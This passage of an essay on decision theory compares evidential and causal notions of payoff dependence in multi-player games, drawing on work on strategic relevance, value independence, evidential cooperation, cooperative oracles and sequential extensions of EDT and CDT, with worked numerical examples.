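The repair fails in other games because evidence, unlike causation, is symmetric. Suppose player 2 receives gifts from both other players, so that u₂ = X₁ + X₃. Her payoff is then evidence about both their choices. If evidential links run in both directions, a chain leads from X₁ to u₂, back to X₃ and on to u₁. We would conclude that player 1's payoff depends on her own choice, even though X₁ and X₃ are independent and she can expect 2 units whatever she does. The chain breaks as it did in the barometer example, here with a payoff as the common effect. We could forbid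 chains that pass through common effects, but we would then be tracing paths through a graph instead of composing one relation with itself.

Evidential payoff dependence is not symmetric between players. Player 1's payoff depends evidentially on player 3's choice, and player 3's payoff on player 1's choice. Player 3's payoff also depends evidentially on player 2's choice, but player 2's payoff does not depend evidentially on player 3's choice. If one variable is evidence of another, the reverse also holds, but player 3's payoff and player 2's choice are a different pair of variables from player 2's payoff and player 3's choice.

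### Effects that conflict or cancel

The union has a problem of its own, which arises even without chains. Suppose player 1's gift to player 2 also costs player 3 something, so that

u₃ = 5·X₂ − k·X₁

If k is 2, making player 1 give lowers player 3's expected payoff from 2.5 to 0.5. Learning that player 1 gave raises it from 0.9 to 2.1, because player 2 probably gave too. Player 3's payoff depends on player 1's choice both causally and evidentially, but the effect is harmful and the evidence is favourable. A relation that only holds or fails to hold cannot represent this difference, so anyone using it to decide whom to thank or compensate would still need the two original quantities.

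If k is 3.2, player 1's gift still lowers player 3's payoff by 3.2 units, but the good news cancels this loss. Player 3 can expect 0.9 units whichever choice she learns player 1 made, so her payoff depends on that choice causally but not evidentially. In the original game, every causal link was also evidential, so the union added nothing to the evidential column, but here it adds this link.

### Missing variables

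Adding or removing a variable in a model can change whether a payoff depends on a choice. Heckerman and Shachter (1994), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, discuss a bet on a fair coin. The chance of winning is 1/2 whether the gambler calls heads or tails, so a model that leaves out the coin needs no arrow from the call to the outcome of the bet. But given how the coin lands, the call determines whether the gambler wins, so a model that includes the coin does need that arrow.

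Suppose Ada calls a coin toss and Bea receives £1 if the call is right. Bea's payoff depends functionally on Ada's call, because the formula for her payoff compares the call with the coin. It does not depend on the call causally or evidentially under the definitions above, because Bea's expected payoff is 50p whichever side Ada calls. But someone who has seen the coin land heads would expect Bea to receive £1 if Ada calls heads and nothing if she calls tails.

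Heckerman and Shachter use a stricter test. They ask which variables would take the same value whatever the decision maker chose, and call these the fixed set. The outcome of the bet is not in the fixed set, even though its probability is the same for either call. Applied to payoffs, this test would count Bea's payoff as depending on Ada's call. But Ada can't use that dependence, since she has no idea which call would help Bea.

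In the three-player example, as with the twins, deleting the shared disposition from the model leaves an arrow from X₁ to X₂ if player 1 acts first. Player 3's payoff then depends causally on player 1's choice in the reduced model, though not in the full one.

### Whose probabilities

Expected payoffs are calculated from someone's beliefs, so people with different information can get different answers. Someone who knows that the shared disposition favours choosing 1 expects player 2 to give with probability 0.9 whatever player 1 does. For her, player 3's expected payoff is 4.5 and does not depend evidentially on player 1's choice. Someone who has already seen player 2's choice also learns nothing more about player 3's payoff from player 1's choice. Both can agree that the payoff does depend evidentially on player 1's choice for an outsider who knows only that the two choices usually match.

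Causal judgments can vary between people too. Heckerman and Shachter treat them as a particular decision maker's judgments, relative to the decisions available to her. A person's genes count as fixed if she can choose only whether to smoke and what to eat, but not if gene therapy becomes available.

We have to say from which player's point of view a payoff depends on a choice, and at what time. Otherwise, a chain of such claims can combine one player's belief that two choices are correlated with another player's belief about what those choices cause, and reach a conclusion that no player has reason to accept.

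### Strategic relevance

In *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2001), the computer scientists Daphne Koller and Brian Milch define a relation between decisions, which avoids the mismatch between choices and payoffs. They draw all the players' decisions and payoffs in one influence diagram. The arrows into a decision come from whatever the player knows when she makes it. Her decision rule specifies, for each thing she might know, how likely she is to choose each act.

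A decision D strategically relies on a decision D′ if changing only the rule for D′ can make an optimal rule for D suboptimal. In that case, D′ is strategically relevant to D.

In the paper's main example, Alice wants to build a patio, but a tree in her neighbour Bob's garden blocks her view of the sea. She considers poisoning the tree. Bob cannot tell whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether it is sick and can call a tree doctor. Alice sees whether a doctor came before she decides whether to build.

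Alice's decision whether to poison the tree depends on Bob's rule, because poisoning it is less useful if he would call a doctor. Bob does not need to know what Alice decided, because he can see whether the tree is sick, and once he knows that, how it became sick makes no difference to whether it will die.

Koller and Milch give a graphical test for strategic relevance, called s-reachability. To test whether D′ is relevant to D:

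1. Find the payoffs of D's player that lie downstream of D. If there are none, D relies on nothing.
2. Add a new direct cause of D′, which stands for the choice of its decision rule.
3. Treat D as known, along with everything its player knows when she makes it.
4. Use d-separation to check whether an open path leads from the new variable to any of the payoffs from step 1. If one does, D′ is s-reachable from D.

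If D′ is not s-reachable from D, D does not rely on D′ in any game with that graph. If it is s-reachable, D relies on D′ in at least one such game, but not necessarily in all of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, Bea's decision is s-reachable from Ada's because both affect Ada's payoff. But under this definition, Ada's best act is to defect whatever Bea's rule is, so her decision does not rely on Bea's. In Hawk and Dove, which has the same graph, Ada should insist if Bea yields and yield if Bea insists, so her decision relies on Bea's.

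One player's decision can depend on another player's rule even when the first player sees the act the rule produced. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm that sees whether an applicant went to university but not whether she is hard-working. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. Suppose 30% of applicants are hard-working. If only hard workers go to university, the firm should hire every graduate. If everyone goes, hiring a graduate is worth −0.5 on average (0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 2) and rejecting her is worth −0.3, so the firm should reject her. The firm sees a degree in both cases, but what the degree is evidence of depends on the applicants' rule.

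### Whether strategic relevance is transitive

Koller and Milch point out that s-reachability need not be symmetric, as with Alice and Bob. They do not discuss whether it is transitive, but another of their examples shows that it isn't.

A road is being built from north to south, and people own plots along both sides. When the road reaches a plot, the owner decides what to build. She can see what stands immediately to the north. Her payoff depends on what she builds, how suitable her land is, and what her neighbours build to the north, south and across the road.

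Suppose Nora, Mia and Sue own three adjacent plots on the same side, in order from north to south. Nora's decision relies on Mia's because Mia will build next to her. Mia's decision relies on Sue's for the same reason. But Nora's decision does not rely on Sue's. What Sue builds does not affect Nora's payoff, and if Nora knows Mia's rule, she can predict what Mia will build without knowing anything about Sue.

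The chain does matter to anyone who has to work out Mia's rule. Her best rule depends on Sue's, so it makes sense to start in the south and work north. Koller and Milch's algorithm does this by grouping decisions that rely on one another, directly or through a chain, and solving the groups in order. In the road example, each group consists of the decisions for two plots that face each other.

This saves a lot of computation. With only four plots and three types of building, a standard solver would need a table with about 4.7 × 10²⁷ entries. The algorithm solved the game with 34 plots in about an hour and 21 minutes. The transitive closure of strategic relevance is therefore useful for choosing the order of calculation, but Nora cannot use it to work out whose rules she has to know.

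*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) breaks up problems with a single decision maker in a similar way. Someone who lives for two periods has to decide how much to spend in each. Only her savings connect the periods, so one can first work out what each amount of savings would be worth to her in the second period, then use the result to decide how much she should spend in the first. Connecting the two parts of the problem therefore takes a function that gives a value to every level of savings, which is far more information than whether one decision depends on the other.

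### What strategic relevance leaves out

Strategic relevance concerns which act is best, not how well a player does. In the prisoner's dilemma, Bea's cooperation raises Ada's payoff by 2 units, but Ada's decision doesn't rely on it. In the three-player example, no player's choice influences her own payoff, so no decision relies on any other, even though someone else's choice entirely determines each player's payoff.

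It also leaves out the correlation between the twins. Under Koller and Milch's definition, a player's act can vary only with what she knows when she chooses. Neither twin can observe the shared disposition, so it can't be a direct cause of either decision, and the twins' acts are independent once we specify their rules. If both could observe it, their acts could be correlated, but neither would learn anything more about the other from her own act. The diagram therefore can't represent Ada's evidential case for cooperating.

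Hammond and colleagues add that strategic relevance assumes a particular standard of rationality, roughly that a player's rule should be optimal even in situations that her opponents' rules make impossible. They extend strategic relevance to other standards, and changing the standard can change which rules are relevant to which. Their "mechanised" diagrams include a variable for each decision rule and a variable for how each other quantity, including each payoff, is determined. An arrow can then run from the variable for how player 3's payoff is determined to the variable for her rule. This arrow links payoffs to choices, but it means that her rule can depend on what her acts would earn her, not on how much she actually receives.

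### The value Causal Markov Condition

The philosopher Olav Vassend has proposed a relation between causal graphs and value. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, defines the value of x given y as what x adds once y is in place:

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y)

X and Y are value independent if u(x | y) = u(x) for all their values, so that each adds the same amount with or without the other. To put numbers on one of his examples, suppose a medicine is worth 10 to you and a glass of orange juice is worth 2. If the two don't interact, having both is worth 12, and the juice adds 2 whether or not you take the medicine. If together they cause a side effect worth −8 to you, having both is worth 4, so the juice subtracts 6 when you take the medicine.

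The ordinary causal Markov condition, a principle about probability, states that a variable's direct causes screen it off from everything not downstream of it. Vassend's condition instead states that a variable's direct effects, its "children" in the graph, screen off its value from everything not upstream of it.

The idea is that a thing is valuable partly because of what it leads to, and everything it leads to comes about through its direct effects. Once we hold those effects fixed, other variables can't change how much value it adds. In Vassend's example, a doctor considers giving a patient an antibiotic, which may relieve symptoms and may cause an adverse reaction. A risk factor makes the reaction more likely, so it normally matters to the value of the drug. But it no longer matters once we take as given whether the patient will have the reaction. If researchers discover that the supposed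 risk factor doesn't cause the reaction, the factor should not affect how the doctor values the drug, whether or not we hold the reaction fixed.

Vassend derives the condition from three assumptions:

- a variable's more distant effects make no difference to the value it adds once its direct effects are given
- intervening on a variable does not change the values attached to parts of the graph that the intervention leaves alone
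- the value of an intervention depends only on its effects, and on other things only insofar as they influence those effects

The last of these comes from CDT, though Vassend argues that the condition is compatible with other views. An act's causes may still matter to its value, so someone who judges acts by their motives can accept the condition as long as the motive appears in the graph as a cause of the act.

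### What v-separation decides

Vassend also gives a graphical test, v-separation, for whether two variables can be value dependent when we hold certain others fixed. The fixed variables block a path if

- the path runs through a fixed variable in one direction, as in X → M → Y
- the path runs through a common effect that is fixed
- the path runs through a common cause, and neither it nor anything upstream of it is fixed

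This is d-separation with all the arrows reversed. If the fixed variables block every path between X and Y, then X and Y are value independent for anyone whose values satisfy the condition. If some path is open, they are value dependent for at least one possible set of values that satisfies the condition.

In the orange juice example, the side effect is a common effect of the juice and the medicine. Until we fix whether it occurs, the value of the juice depends on the medicine. Once we fix it, any loss of 8 is already counted, and the juice adds 2 with or without the medicine.

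A common cause, by contrast, connects two variables as evidence, but value does not pass between them through it. In the three-player example, the only path between player 1's choice and player 3's payoff runs through the shared disposition, so the two are value independent. Here the test gives the same result as the causal column of the table, not the evidential one.

Value dependence does not chain either. Reversing the arrows turns a common cause into a common effect, so every case where evidential dependence fails to chain has a corresponding case for value dependence. The disposition can be value dependent with both player 1's choice and player 2's, even though the two choices are value independent of each other.

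Values do combine in another way under Vassend's condition. If a set of variables includes all the direct effects of its members, its total value is the sum of what each variable adds given its direct effects. One can therefore assess values step by step, from the final effects back to their causes. The test requires the graph to include every shared effect of any two variables in it. With this method, someone who discovers that she has left one out, such as the reaction between the juice and the medicine, only has to value the new effect and reconsider its direct causes.

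Vassend's relation is tidy, but it has no direction, because value independence is symmetric. It also leaves out probability. The condition constrains how much value an act adds given its effects, but an act's expected value also depends on how likely those effects are. Vassend notes that a factor that makes symptom relief more likely can change the antibiotic's expected value without changing its value given whether relief occurs.

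This omission determines the result in Ada's case. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting adds 1 to her payoff whatever Bea does. The 1.28 units in favour of cooperating come entirely from the probability that Bea will choose as Ada does.

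## Who has reason to help whom in a network of players

The people Ada can help may differ from those who can help her. Under EDT, whether she should help anyone depends on who can benefit whom and on whose choices her own choice is evidence about. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) draws an arrow from one player to another if the first can benefit the second, and treats the correlation between their decisions separately.

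"Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making" is about cooperation between agents who live too far apart in a vast universe ever to interact, but who care about what happens in each other's regions. It builds on Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality, that people who reason alike should cooperate because each one's cooperating makes it more likely that the others will. In one example, 20 people who think alike choose, without communicating, between giving $2 to each of the others and taking $5 for themselves. Each gets $38 if they all give and $5 if they all take. Under causal decision theory (CDT), each should take, because taking adds $5 whatever the others do.

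### Help that goes round a ring

In Oesterheld's "donation circle", each of six players can either give $5 to the next player or keep $2 for herself. Nobody can repay the person who helped her, but Oesterheld argues that the players still have reason to give. If Ada is one of the players, the player before her faces the same choice and thinks the same way, so her giving is evidence that he gives to her.

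Suppose that helping costs c and gives the next player b, and that Ada's choice matches the previous player's with probability 0.82, as the twins' choices did. Her expected payoff is

- 0.82b − c if she helps
- 0.18b if she does not

Under EDT she should therefore help when 0.64b exceeds c. With Oesterheld's figures, helping is worth $3.20 − $2 = $1.20 more than keeping the money. Under CDT she should never help, because the only effect of helping on her own payoff is the loss of c.

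By Oesterheld's general threshold, Ada has reason to help only if b exceeds c / [P(C | C) − P(C | D)]. Here C means helping, D means not helping, and each term is the probability that the player who could help Ada does so, given Ada's own choice. The threshold does not depend on how strongly Ada's choice correlates with that of the player she helps.

If the game were repeated, the players would also have a causal reason to help. Each could pass on whatever treatment she received, so Ada's help would eventually come back to her. But if even one player failed to pass it on, it would never reach Ada. Oesterheld points out that the evidential reason does not weaken as the ring grows, because it depends only on Ada's correlation with one other player.

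This is true if all the players share a single disposition. Suppose instead that the first player taught the second, the second taught the third, and so on. Suppose also that each player's disposition matches her teacher's with probability 0.82, and that everyone follows her disposition. The sixth player, who can help the first, is five steps away from her. The first player's helping raises the probability that the sixth helps by only 0.64⁵, or about 0.11, so b has to be more than nine times c.

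### Ladders and unknown positions

Help can also flow in one direction only. In the "donation ladder", the players form a long line and each can help only those further down. Nobody can help the first player, and the last player can't help anyone. Even if the game were repeated, no help could return to the player who gave it.

Players who don't know their positions still have an evidential reason to give, because all but the first have someone before them. If each player can help only the next one and is equally likely to be in any of the n positions, EDT recommends helping when 0.64b × (n − 1)/n exceeds c. With a benefit b of $5 and a cost c of $2, three players are enough.

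If the players know their positions, cooperation can unravel. The first player has nothing to gain, so she keeps her money. The second realises that the first will keep hers whatever he does, so he keeps his too, and so on down the line. Oesterheld notes that they would all cooperate if they did not know their positions, or if they could commit before finding out. He also suggests that a player far down the line may do better not to think about what the first player will do.

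He applies the same reasoning to a powerful civilisation that meets a weak one. The weak civilisation can never repay the powerful one for sparing it. But if the powerful civilisation doesn't know whether a stronger one exists, sparing the weak one may be evidence that a stronger one would spare it.

Reciprocity is therefore unnecessary, though Oesterheld allows one exclusion. Players can refuse to help those who never cooperate for reasons of this kind, because that rule doesn't exclude anyone who does. Rules that exclude more players are risky, since a player who looks for excuses to leave others out has evidence that others will do the same to her.

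### When a third player's choice matters

In the ring, only one other player's choice affects what Ada receives. Now suppose that Cal shares the players' disposition, and that when he helps a friend of his, it costs Ada h. The evidential value of Ada's helping becomes

0.64b − c − 0.64h

With b = 5 and c = 2, she should stop helping once h exceeds 1.875. Her links to the players on either side of her are unchanged, but her helping is now also evidence that Cal will harm her.

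We can still work out what Ada should do from her correlation with each player separately, because the effects of their choices add up. If the effects interact, even knowing the exact strength of every pairwise correlation may not be enough. Suppose helping costs Ada $3, and she gets $5 only if Bea and Cal both help. In each of the following populations, every player helps half the time, and any two players make the same choice with probability 0.82.

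| | Bea and Cal both help if Ada helps | Bea and Cal both help if Ada does not | Ada's gain from helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | −$0.70 |
| Population 2 | 0.82 | 0 | $1.10 |

Under EDT, Ada should help in the second population but not in the first. A diagram of pairwise links would be the same for both populations, even if we labelled each link with the strength of the correlation.

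### What a compromise is worth

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, rules out such interactions by assuming that each player's payoff is a sum of contributions from all the players. He gives each player a type, which consists of her values and her circumstances. If there are n players, the expected payoff for a player of type t is

u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ_t′ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t)

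Here u(t′, t) is what a player of type t′ contributes to a player of type t, and p(t′ | t) is the probability that a player of type t assigns to any other player being of type t′. When there are many players, what a player does for herself hardly matters.

A compromise benefits a player if she expects to gain more from other types' concessions than she expects to lose from the concessions of players who share her values. If she is certain that everyone is of her own type, she has nobody to trade with.

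Treutlein shows that the gains can shrink quickly as players become less confident that the other type exists. Suppose there are two types, and that resources devoted to a type's values are worth the square root of their amount to that type. If each type thinks that half the other players are of the other type, they should split their resources evenly between the two types' values, and both gain about 41%. If each thinks that only a quarter are, they should devote 10% of their resources to each other's values, and they gain about 5%. The gains fall because a player is less likely to receive help from the other type and receives less when she does. With logarithmic returns, the gains fall more slowly.

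Treutlein considers the Nash bargaining solution as a way to choose among compromises. It maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. He proves that this solution is a dependency equilibrium if the alternative to agreement is a Nash equilibrium, so correlated players can have beliefs that support it. But it is sometimes unstable, because some players can do better by leaving and cooperating among themselves.

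Two players who cooperate can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Treutlein shows that in some games this rules out any stable compromise that is at least as good for everyone as the Nash equilibrium.

### The prisoners and the jailer

We might want to ignore the losses of a bystander who only wishes that others would not cooperate. To do so, we need a rule for who belongs to the game. *Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes one, which Garrabrant developed with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon.

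The players are computer programs that can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that reports how likely each program is to produce a given output. The oracle can answer questions even about programs that consult it. Suppose Ada and Bea are two such programs in a prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates with the same probability as the other. Every shared probability from 0 to 1 is then consistent. If Ada cooperates with probability p and Bea with probability q, their payoffs are

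- Ada: 2q − p
- Bea: 2p − q

These are the payoffs from the original dilemma minus 1. When p and q are equal, each player gets p, so both do best if they are certain to cooperate.

Requiring a Pareto optimal outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain without someone else losing, can fail to rule anything out. Suppose there is also a jailer who has no choices to make and whose payoff is −(p + q), where p and q are the other two players' payoffs. The three payoffs always add up to zero, so every outcome is Pareto optimal. Garrabrant points out that the same problem arises whenever we consider all possible programs, because for every program there is another with the opposite preferences.

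A later *Cooperative Oracles* post solves this by giving each player a dependency set. It contains everyone whose choices enter into the player's payoff or into her strategy for responding to others. The post then takes the transitive closure, so that chains of such links count too. A change counts as an improvement for a player if

- she gains
- nobody she depends on loses
- everyone who does not depend on her acts as before

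Raising both prisoners' probability of cooperating from 0.5 to 1 raises each prisoner's payoff from 0.5 to 1. It lowers the jailer's payoff from −1 to −2, but neither prisoner depends on him, so his loss doesn't block the change and the prisoners cooperate.

The closure is useful here because it determines whose losses count, even if some of the players it connects do not affect each other, as in the earlier loop of gifts.

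Suppose the jailer chooses whether to whistle at work. Whistling affects nobody, but he and the prisoners share a disposition that favours both whistling and cooperating. His whistling is therefore evidence that the prisoners will cooperate, and so evidence about their payoffs. If we counted evidential links as dependence, even a very weak correlation would put him in both prisoners' dependency sets. All three would then belong to one game, his losses would count, and every outcome would be Pareto optimal again.

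Weak causal links create the same problem. One reader of the post imagined a jailer who must give an extra 10⁻¹⁰ units to whichever prisoner he chooses. The prisoners then depend on him, and his losses can block their cooperation, although they should surely still ignore him. The reader concluded that this notion of dependence is "too binary". The reply was that this is right, and that the group had not found a better notion.

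In the comments on *Cooperative Oracles*, another reader suggested measuring how much one player's payoff can swing with another's choice:

max over Xⱼ of uᵢ − min over Xⱼ of uᵢ

Bea's choice can change Ada's payoff by 2 units and the jailer's by only 10⁻¹⁰, so this measure separates Ada from the jailer. But we would still need a cut-off to decide who belongs to the game.

Another suggestion was to look for outcomes where no group of players can guarantee itself a better outcome, whatever the other players do. This is close to Treutlein's idea of stability. It rules out mutual defection, because the prisoners can both gain by cooperating and the jailer cannot stop them.

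Garrabrant called his dependency relation "clunky" and syntactic. It records which programs a program queries, so a prisoner who queried the jailer and ignored the answer would still bring the jailer into the game. Garrabrant planned a post on alternative notions of dependence, but later wrote that he had stopped working on the series.

### Helping those who can influence you

So far, the players have agreed about how their choices correlate. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden considers the case where they disagree. He says that Alice has "acausal influence" on Bob to the extent that her taking an action raises her own probability that Bob takes the analogous one.

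In his example, Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice thinks her choice shifts the probability of Bob's analogous choice by 0.5 but leaves the probability of Carol's unchanged. Bob thinks the same about his choice and Carol's, and Carol thinks the same about hers and Alice's.

If Alice sends money to Bob, that is evidence that Bob will send money to Carol, which is worth nothing to Alice. If Alice sends money to Carol, that is evidence that Bob will send money to Alice, and her expected gain is 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. She should therefore help Carol, who can influence her, rather than Bob, whom she can influence.

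Influence can run one way between two players even though evidential dependence is symmetric, because the symmetry holds only within one person's beliefs, and each player has her own. Finnveden describes a ring in which each player sees the choice of the player on her right before making her own. Her choice then gives her little evidence about the player on her right, whose choice she already knows, but it may give her strong evidence about the player on her left. The player on her right has not seen her choice, so he can still regard his own as evidence about it.

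Finnveden thinks such influence gives players a reason to help only if it runs in a closed circle, or perhaps along an infinite line. In a finite line, the last player would have no one to influence and so no reason to help.

He then asks which correlations the players should investigate. Suppose each player's influence is complete or absent with equal probability, independently of the others'. A player can pay $0.10 to learn whether any one of these influences is real. Alice also expects Bob to follow the analogous policy if she influences him.

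| Alice's policy | She expects to pay | She expects to receive | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send money to Carol regardless | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Send it only if Alice influences Bob | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Send it only if Carol influences Alice | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

If Alice helps only when she influences Bob, Bob helps only when he influences Carol. Half the time he finds that he doesn't, and Alice gets nothing. If Alice instead helps only when Carol influences her, Bob helps only when Alice influences him. She loses nothing by this, because in the cases where Bob refuses, her choice had no influence on his.

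An evidential reasoner in this position should therefore find out who can influence her, but she has no reason to find out whom she can influence. Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild" and says he is still puzzled by it. The advice is more familiar when two players have the same beliefs and opportunities, since they should gather easily obtained evidence about whether their correlation is strong enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

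The argument assumes that nobody can observe or predict anyone else's choice. Alice also has to ignore her own decision when she estimates Carol's influence, because once her decision is taken as known, nothing Carol does can change its probability. Similarly, *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* tentatively suggests that learning a lot about a partner helps in trades where agents check whether the other is cooperating, but may do harm where they rely only on correlation.

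### Disagreements that no observation settles

Finnveden gives two examples of what Alice might learn about her influence on Bob. She might learn an ordinary fact, such as whether he reasons as she does. Or she might already know all the relevant facts about both of them and learn only how strong a correlation she would infer from those facts on reflection.

It is unclear what would make an inference from one player's choice to another's correct. When Ada deliberates, she predicts what Bea will do if Ada helps and what Bea will do if Ada doesn't. Ada then either helps or doesn't, so at most one of these predictions can be tested. Two people could agree about everything anyone will ever observe and still disagree about how strongly the players' choices correlate.

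Such disagreements can persist. Suppose Alice does not commit to cooperating because she expects Bob to respond badly, when he would have responded well. She never commits, so neither of them finds out that she was wrong. Talking may not help, because Bob has to judge what Alice's words imply about her behaviour in situations that may never arise.

If Ada sometimes chose at random, she could learn how others respond to her act, but not how their choices correlate with the ones she makes deliberately, because a random choice is an intervention. Records of how often similar people choose alike would be more useful, provided those people deliberated as she does. The gains from cooperation might also favour reasoners who come to share judgments, though how strongly is uncertain.

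Even one such disagreement can stop cooperation in the ring. Let b be 5 and c be 2 again, and suppose everyone thinks that helping raises the probability of receiving help by 0.64, except for one sceptic who thinks the increase is only 0.3. The sceptic expects helping to bring him 1.5 at a cost of 2, so he doesn't help. If the next player knows this, her choice is no longer evidence about his, and she has no reason to help either. If the players after her can follow this reasoning, they each stop helping in turn, as they did in the ladder when the players knew their positions.

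## Decision theories that combine the two relations

Under EDT, Ada counts the full 1.28 units that her cooperating leads her to expect from Bea, while under CDT she counts none of it. Some philosophers have looked for a rule that uses both kinds of dependence. Others have argued that there is only one kind, so the two rules, properly understood, cannot conflict. If any of these proposals worked, it might give a single relation of dependence that chains.

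### Weighing one expected payoff against the other

Nozick noticed that people's choices in Newcomb's problem shift with the amounts of money. If the transparent box held only £1, some people who normally take both boxes would leave it behind. If it held nearly as much as the blue box might, some who normally take one box would take both. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he therefore proposed that agents maximise a weighted sum. In its simplest form, an act is worth

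w × E[U | a] + (1 − w) × E[U | do(a)]

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of evidential value. Nozick also added a term for what the act symbolises.

In the twins case, cooperating has an evidential value 0.28 higher than defecting and a causal value 1 lower. If w is the weight on evidential value and 1 − w the weight on causal value, Ada should cooperate when 0.28w exceeds 1 − w, which requires w to be above about 0.78. In Newcomb's problem with a 95% reliable predictor, taking one box is worth £899,000 more evidentially and £1,000 less causally, so she should take one box if w is above about 0.001. Someone who gave the two values equal weight would take one box but defect against her twin. She would take both boxes if the transparent box held more than £450,000.

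Ada's weighted gain from cooperating is −1 + 1.28w. In terms of Joyce's split between cause-to-effect and backtracking dependence, the causal part (−1) always counts in full, and w is the fraction of the backtracking part (1.28) that counts. But it is hard to see what would make any particular fraction correct. If Bea's probable cooperation gives Ada a reason to cooperate, it is unclear why she should count only 60% of it, and if it gives her no reason, it is unclear why she should count any of it.

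Nozick held that both principles are legitimate and that the weights measure how much force each one has, not how unsure we are about which is correct. We can estimate the weight a person uses from the sum at which she switches from one box to two, but we can't infer from this what weight she ought to use.

### Hedging between the theories

A weight is easier to justify if it does represent uncertainty. In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), William MacAskill and colleagues consider an altruist who is unsure whether EDT or CDT is correct. They argue that she should consider how much is at stake under each theory, and often follow EDT even if she thinks CDT is more likely to be right, because correlated decision makers raise the stakes under EDT but not under CDT.

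For example, suppose someone plays Newcomb's game for charity, and the transparent box holds £700,000. Taking one box is worth £200,000 more than taking both evidentially, and £700,000 less causally. If she weights the theories by how probable she finds them, she should take one box only if her credence in EDT is above 0.78.

Suppose that many other people are playing the same game for the same charity, and that each one's choice matches hers with probability 0.82. The probability that any one of them takes one box is then 0.64 higher if she takes one box than if she doesn't, so each additional player adds £128,000 to the evidential expected value of her taking one box. Causally, she still loses £700,000 by taking one box. With 100 other players, a credence in EDT of just over 5% is enough for her to take one box, and with 10,000 it is about 0.05%.

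The argument needs a common scale for the two theories' stakes. Dividing all the evidential values by 1,000 would leave EDT's recommendations unchanged, but it would greatly raise the credence in EDT needed to justify following them. If we instead rescaled the values so that both theories always had equal stakes, the altruist would follow the theory she found more probable, regardless of the number of other players.

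MacAskill and colleagues have a fairly good reply to this. Rival moral theories may disagree about what is valuable, but EDT and CDT can value every outcome identically and differ only in which probabilities they use. A pound given to charity is worth the same under both, which gives them a common scale.

Weighting does not solve the problem of composition, whether the weights represent force or credence. We still have to calculate the two expected payoffs separately, each with its own conditions for chaining, and adding the weighted payoffs can create new cancellations. In the version of the three-player example where player 1's gift also harms player 3, the gift lowers player 3's expected payoff by 2 causally and raises it by 1.2 evidentially. If w is 0.625, the weighted effects cancel out. Player 3's payoff then depends on player 1's choice causally and evidentially, but not in the weighted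 sense.

### Choosing step by step

Most decisions are part of a series, and an agent's past acts are usually evidence for her, whichever decision theory she accepts. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter 2018) extends both theories to an agent who repeatedly acts and then observes something. A state hidden from her may influence both her acts and her observations.

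Let h be the history so far, a her next act and e her next observation. Her policy, π, gives an act for every history she might encounter. In each version of the theory, the value of an act has the form

V(h, a) = Σ_e p(e) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

where u(e) is the payoff that comes with the observation and V(h, a, e) is the value of following the policy from then on. The versions differ in the probability p(e):

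- conditioning on the next act: P(e | h, a)
- conditioning on the whole policy: P(e | h, a, π)
- intervening: P(e | h, do(a))

There are two evidential versions because an agent can treat either her next act or her whole plan as evidence. Everitt and colleagues prove that there is only one causal version, since setting her future acts would give her no evidence about what she will observe next.

The two evidential versions disagree in an example about a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Half of all agents have it. An agent can pay a doctor 4 units to remove any infection, and an untreated infection costs her 10. Without treatment, healthy agents always meet a kitten, while infected agents meet one with probability 0.2. Petting the kitten is worth 1 unit. Infected agents pet it with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2. Petting is therefore strong enough evidence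 of infection that an agent following either evidential version would leave the kitten alone.

An agent who conditions only on her next act should see the doctor. If she doesn't, she has a 40% chance of falling ill without meeting a kitten. If she does meet one and leaves it alone, the probability that she is infected is 1/21. Skipping the doctor is therefore worth

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) ≈ −4.3

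which is worse than paying 4. An agent who conditions on her whole policy takes comfort in advance from the fact that she would leave a kitten alone. Everitt and colleagues calculate that skipping the doctor is worth about −3.5 to her, so she stays at home.

This result depends on a detail of the model. Everitt and colleagues condition on a policy by ruling out every history that conflicts with it. An agent who never meets a kitten cannot break a policy of leaving kittens alone, so this method alone would not rule out the infected agents who fall ill without meeting one. But the model gives those agents a second act with no consequences. Half of them choose differently from the policy, so conditioning on it rules out half of these histories. If we remove the second act, skipping the doctor is worth about −5.1, and both evidential versions recommend seeing the doctor.

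The example can be repaired if the agent regards her policy as a trait she has whether or not she meets a kitten. Being someone who would leave a kitten alone lowers the probability of infection from 0.5 to 0.2. Skipping the doctor is then worth −2, and the two versions again give different answers.

### When an intervention becomes evidence

The causal version alternates between the two relations, treating an act as an intervention when the agent chooses it and as evidence about the hidden state from the next step onwards.

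Suppose Ada immediately receives the 1 unit for defecting, but the 2 units from Bea's cooperation would arrive a day later, and she learns nothing in between. The formula calculates the later payment from a history that already includes Ada's act, so it uses the evidential probabilities. The causal version therefore recommends cooperating. If both payments arrived together, the causal version would recommend defecting.

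A causal decision theorist should not accept that Ada's choice depends on the date of payment. The theorist could avoid this by still treating the first act as an intervention when calculating the value of later steps. But once Ada has cooperated, she should be willing to bet on Bea's cooperation at odds that reflect a probability of 0.82. Ada's plan would therefore have to use different probabilities from the ones she expects to have when she carries it out.

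Each of the three versions calculates the probability of the next observation from a full model of the hidden state, the acts and the observations, rather than by chaining one dependence to another. But an agent who alternates between the relations also has to decide when an act stops being an intervention and becomes evidence.

### Treating options as interventions

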